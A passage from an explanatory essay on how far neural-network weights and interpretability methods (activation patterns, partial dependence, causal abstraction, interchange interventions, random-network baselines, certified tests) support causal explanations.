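A large weight can also belong to an input that is unrelated to what is being predicted. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe and colleagues, 2014) explains how this happens. Neuroscientists often train a *decoder* to predict what a person is seeing or doing from brain recordings, then look at the weights to see which parts of the brain were involved.

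Suppose there are two recording channels:

- channel 1 = signal + noise
- channel 2 = noise

The decoder can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1, with weights of 1 and −1. The weights have equal magnitude, but channel 2 contains no signal. It is useful only because it measures the noise in channel 1. The weight of −1 therefore does not mean that activity at channel 2 falls when the signal rises.

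Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an *activation pattern*. For a decoder with one output, this is the covariance of each channel with the output, divided by the output's variance. If the signal and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the pattern is 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, which correctly shows that only channel 1 contains the signal.

The weights and the pattern differ because they describe opposite directions. Brain activity causes the recordings, but the decoder calculates the activity from the recordings, much as the equation X = 0.4Y calculates a cause from its effect. The decoder's weights are still the exact effects of the recordings on its output, so raising the reading from channel 2 by 1 lowers the output by 1.

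### When a model's response does reveal a cause

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2021) gives conditions under which a model's response to an input has a causal meaning. It starts from the *partial dependence plot*, a common tool that shows the average prediction for each value of one input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same average.

Zhao and Hastie noticed that this calculation has the same form as Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, a formula for the effect of an intervention in the world:

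average outcome under do(X = x) = average over C of E[Y | X = x, C]

Here C is a set of other variables, and E[Y | X = x, C] is the average outcome among people with those values. A well-trained network can estimate this average. The plot then shows the total effect of X if C blocks every path that connects X and Y through a cause of X and contains nothing that X affects. Checking these two conditions requires a causal diagram, which has to come from knowledge of the subject.

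The conditions apply to one input at a time. In the savings network, education affects both income and savings, so a plot for income needs to adjust for education, and it does. If there are no hidden common causes, the slope of 0.5 is the true total effect of income. The plot for education fails because it holds income fixed, and education affects income. Training a new network without income would fix this. Substituting the second equation into the first gives savings = education + 0.5 × other causes + noise, so if the other causes are unrelated to education, the new network would learn the correct total effect, 1.

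Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, asked when a model's response identifies a *direct* cause. They considered yes/no inputs and measured the average change in the prediction when one input changes from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. They proved that this change is non-zero for the direct causes of the outcome, and zero for every other input, if four conditions hold:

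- The data include every relevant variable.
- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.
- The model gives exactly the right probabilities.
- No causal effects cancel out in a way that hides a connection in the data.

The model that predicts X from Y fails the second condition, because its input is an effect of the quantity it predicts. This condition is often easy to check, since someone who knows the order of events can usually tell which measurements came after the outcome. The third condition can only hold approximately, because a trained model will almost never give a response of exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold for what counts as zero.

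The first condition is the hardest to meet, and Cheng and colleagues also studied what happens when some causes are hidden. The model can then respond to a *proxy*, an input that is merely an effect of a hidden cause. They accept proxies as suitable substitutes for the hidden causes. This may be reasonable for judging whether a model has learned something relevant, but changing a proxy doesn't change its hidden cause. For example, stained teeth are a proxy for smoking, but whitening them wouldn't prevent cancer.

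The model may also respond to something that affects the proxy. Suppose coffee stains teeth but has no effect on cancer. If a patient has stained teeth and drinks a lot of coffee, the stains are weaker evidence of smoking, so a good model will predict a lower risk of cancer. Coffee would get a negative weight and seem to protect against cancer. This matches Haufe and colleagues' example, with smoking as the signal, coffee as the noise and stained teeth as the first channel. Cheng and colleagues suggest a test that would catch this error. Under their assumptions, we can rule out coffee drinking as a cause if it is unrelated to cancer when we ignore the other inputs. Some other false causes would pass this test.

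In simulations with every variable observed, Cheng and colleagues generally found more than 90% of the direct causes. With six hidden causes that had no observed proxy and no observed cause of their own, the figure fell to about 70%. These percentages appear to count only the true causes found. A model that responded to every input would then score 100%, so the percentages are weak evidence about false causes.

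A test on simulated car insurance claims shows why good prediction can't replace these conditions. Logistic regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) both predicted the cost of repairing the customer's car with 98.6% accuracy. The direct causes of this cost were the damage to the car, its value and whether it had been stolen. The six inputs with the largest effects in the logistic regression all described damage or theft. Two of the top five inputs in the forest described the severity of the accident, which affected the cost only through the damage. An expert who already knew the direct causes could tell which model was closer to the truth, but no one could tell from the accuracy scores, which were the same.

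## What does a causal reading of weights add to an explanation?

A list of a network's weights, biases and activation functions is a complete and exact causal description of the network, but few people would accept it as an explanation of what the network does. We need an account of what an explanation is for to see what the list lacks.

### What-if questions

On the *interventionist* view, which the philosopher James Woodward developed at length, explaining something means showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) quotes Woodward and Hitchcock's version, in which an explanation gives people the resources to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The changes they had in mind are interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because forcing the needle down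 wouldn't bring rain.

By this standard, a weight does explain something, but only how one sum would change if one earlier activation were different and the others stayed the same.

*A Tale of Two Effects* (Hitchcock, 2001) distinguishes the *net effect* of a cause, the difference it makes by all routes together, from its *component effects*, its contributions along particular routes. The net effect is the total effect, and the direct effect is the component along the route that avoids every mediator. For example, the contraceptive pill lowers the risk of thrombosis overall, but it has two component effects with opposite signs.

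Whether someone needs the direct or the total effect depends on their question. The direct contributions of GPT-2 Small's name movers help explain how the intact model produced its answer. Their total effect shows what deleting them would do, and it is much smaller because other parts of the model compensate for the deletion, which is called self-repair.

Direct effects are more useful than total effects when someone plans to alter the connections. In the earlier system with z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = −20z₁ + 5z₂, the total effect of z₁ on z₃ is 0. If an engineer cuts the connection from z₁ to z₂, the total effect becomes −20. The engineer could have predicted this from the direct effect, but not from the total effect of 0. In the intact system, however, the direct effect alone would wrongly predict that changing z₁ changes z₃.

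The path formula computes total effects from a complete set of direct effects, but small errors build up along the paths of a large network, as they did in the attribution graphs. Researchers therefore still have to run an intervention to learn its effects.

*Causality and Scientific Inquiry* (2026) separates a mechanistic side of causation from a difference-making side. Direct and total effects both fall on the difference-making side, because each is a difference that an intervention makes. For a direct effect, the intervention also holds the mediators fixed.

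### Grouping units into variables

The weights contain the answers to all these questions, but in a form that people can't use. The Stanford AI Lab points out in a post that anyone can work through a network's mathematical operations one by one, but will still not know whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare this to neuroscience in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Many authors have argued that even if scientists could record and control every neuron in a brain, they would still be far from explaining thought, because good explanations of thought use higher-level variables.

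*Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether such variables are there. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's so that matching interventions on the two have matching results.

The Stanford post uses a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it works like this:

- subtotal = x₁ + x₂
- y = subtotal + x₃

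With inputs of 1, 3 and 5, the subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9. With 4, 5 and 6, the subtotal is 9 and the answer is 15. An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on the first input but replaces the subtotal with the one from the second. The answer is then 9 + 5 = 14. If the network works the same way, the matching swap inside it should also give 14.

Here is an invented network that adds correctly:

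- h₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃
- h₂ = −x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃
- y = h₁ + h₂

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Inputs 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| First input, with h₁ from the second | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| First input, with h₂ from the second | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First input, with the subtotal from the second | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Neither hidden unit equals the subtotal, so swapping a single unit gives the wrong answer. But (2h₁ + h₂)/3 always equals the subtotal, and (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 always equals the third number. Changing the subtotal to 9 while keeping the third number at 5 requires setting h₁ to 13 and h₂ to 1. The output is then 14, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is right, although looking at any single weight or unit would not have suggested it.

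The test can also reject a hypothesis, such as that the network adds the last two numbers first. The inputs 1, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 5 give the same hidden activations, but their last two numbers add up to 8 and 7, so no translation of the hidden activations can give that sum for both inputs.

In larger networks, researchers search for the right combinations automatically. *Distributed alignment search* trains a rotation of the activations so that swaps in the network match swaps in the algorithm as often as possible. The share that match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether both pairs match. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to any grouping of the network's individual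 units until they rotated the activations.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Because the search chooses the translation, a good match might reflect the translation more than the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem can be total. If the translation can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

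- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The adding network doesn't meet the second condition, which is why the wrong algorithm couldn't fit it. Transformers with random weights almost certainly do meet it, if we ignore rounding. A flexible enough translation can then effectively recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do after a swap, and set new activations that make the network do the same.

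Sutter and colleagues compared language models with an algorithm for choosing the right one of two names. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the match was 100% even for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

One reply is to test the translation on new material. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. This is a good reason to reject the translation on the interventionist view too, because we can use it to answer few what-if questions beyond the ones used to fit it. However, the translation had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set wouldn't have exposed the problem.

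Another reply is to allow only linear translations. As a 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the names task, the linear translation's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, while the most flexible translation was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations. They advise using them when there is reason to think the model stores the information linearly, and otherwise examining the trade-off between a translation's complexity and its accuracy. Geiger and colleagues think the choice should depend on what we want from an explanation, especially how well it generalises and predicts.

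But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear translations can mislead too. A simplified version of its argument needs only two units. Unit g is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. Unit n is negative when the subject is singular and positive when it is plural. Only n has an outgoing weight, and n determines whether the verb is "is" or "are".

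We can also describe the same two units with the variables u = g and v = n − 2g. For "the man", g and n are both −1, so u is −1 and v is 1. If we swap in u = 1 from a sentence about a woman and hold v at 1, then n becomes v + 2u = 3 and the verb becomes plural. The verb changes only because holding v fixed forces n to change. The direct and total effects of g on the verb are both zero, even though the swap makes gender appear to control it.

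The same thing happened in real models. In Pythia-1B, a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. A more worrying case involved carrying a one in addition, which researchers had considered a plausible part of Llama 3.1 8B's method. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and a translation of this kind could make such changes. It combined a direction that distinguished problems with a carry from those without and a separate direction that moved answers up or down by ten.

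When Sutter and colleagues removed both directions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The supposed carry variable therefore seems to contribute little to the model's accuracy, although self-repair could hide some of its importance. The researchers conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

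*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggests that whether such a result is a failure depends on the goal. A translation that reliably changes the verb is useful for controlling the output, but it doesn't show how the network chooses verbs.

### Interventions that real inputs could produce

Some interventions are misleading because they put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural range, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature by up to 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes several attempts to prevent this. One takes activations from other real inputs, and another uses a model trained on real activations to move altered activations back towards real ones.

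In November 2026, Bleher proposed a stricter method, which changes the input instead of overwriting the activation. In a network with two unconnected units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x), the input x = 3 gives a = 3 and b = 6. An ordinary ablation sets a to 0 and leaves b at 6, a combination that no input can produce. Bleher's method makes the smallest change to the input that gradually reduces a to 0. This moves x from 3 to 0, so b also falls to 0, and the network can reach every state along the way.

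The drawback is that both units changed because x did, so the fall in b isn't an effect of a. Bleher tested the method on small networks that classify points by which quadrant of a plane they are in. In two networks designed by hand, at most half of the links the method found ran from a unit to one it feeds directly, and some ran from a later layer to an earlier one. These links show what else would have been different if a different input had left a unit inactive. That can be worth knowing, but it doesn't show what the unit does to the rest of the network.

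The method also found structure in networks with random weights. For one design, Bleher compared 12 structures from untrained networks with those from a trained network on the same quadrants, and five of the untrained ones were larger. Bleher concludes that the size of a structure doesn't show that the network learned it. Researchers who use this method should therefore report results for untrained networks too. They should also report their choice of inputs and their correction for multiple tests, since both affected Bleher's results.

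### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. They had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for chance. The paper argues that AI research has a similar problem, because many popular methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

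One of its experiments used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early Google language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words themselves, so a probe can succeed even if the network has computed nothing useful.

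The comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the trained network were no different from the random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Some findings pass this test. For example, the last layers of Pythia-160M represented the locations of places significantly better than random layers did when given the same word representations.

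Random networks cast doubt on the labels and groupings that researchers add, such as "sentiment" or "carry", but not on the causal reading of an individual weight. Even a random weight is the exact effect of one unit on the sum entering another.

Comparing with random networks doesn't help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. The paper gives an example in which units A and B both copy a yes/no input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose a researcher tests each possible circuit by setting the units outside it to 0:

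| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Prediction when X = 0 and A is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test in the middle columns. Preferring the smallest doesn't single out one circuit, because the A-only and B-only circuits are the same size. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the B-only circuit, and setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit. If a researcher has done only the usual test, the paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit instead of picking one.

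It also wants researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state:

- which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, which interventions they tested and which kinds of explanation they considered
- how much error remains in the best explanation
- how much the result varies with the data, random seeds and choices of analysis
- how it compares with random networks or other suitable controls
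- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal

### Certified tests

In July 2026, Asiaee proposed a way to put error bars on claims about interventions. The researcher specifies the inputs and interventions the claim covers, and a measure that scores each result from 0 to 1. The method gives an interval for the average score across all those inputs and interventions. Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when they look good. This makes ordinary intervals too optimistic, but Asiaee's intervals stay valid however often someone checks.

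This protection makes the interval wider. After 5,000 tests, a standard 95% interval for a number of tests fixed in advance extends 0.019 either side of the estimate, while the simplest version that allows repeated checking extends 0.046. A more elaborate version narrows when the scores vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to confirm a claim.

Asiaee's experiments show how much a result can depend on the choice of interventions. One experiment removed half of the 512 units in a hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then swapped some of the remaining activations with those from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. Calling the reduced network faithful could describe either result, so Asiaee recommends reporting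 results for both weak and strong interventions. He also recommends that researchers who pick the best of many circuits report intervals corrected for that selection alongside the uncorrected estimates.

A score can have a narrow interval and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the false carry variable in Llama could pass a certified test of how often swaps give the predicted answer.

### From the model to the world

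Even a well-tested explanation of a network describes the network, not the world it makes predictions about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers usually use "feature" to mean any meaningful information they can extract from a network's activations, without making a strong claim about the process that produced the data. If a network predicts lung cancer from stained teeth, the best explanation of its prediction will mention the stains, even though they don't cause the cancer.

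In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman accepts Woodward's view that a scientific explanation identifies causes. He argues that machine learning can provide such an explanation when researchers build a model for causal inference. They need a causal diagram, and can then use neural networks to estimate the strength of the causal relationships it shows.

Buijsman is more cautious about ordinary predictive networks. New techniques can extract structural equations from them, but the equations will often leave out confounders or include causal links that don't exist in the world. A network can also predict well while violating physical laws such as the conservation of energy. He therefore regards the extracted equations as candidate explanations that scientists still have to test.

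Finding the same equations repeatedly would not be enough to show that they are causally correct. Buijsman describes a neural-network method for inferring causal diagrams whose results depend on its random starting weights. In 100 runs on the same data, it found one true arrow 54 times and drew it backwards 35 times. In 95 of the runs, it also drew the same false arrow.
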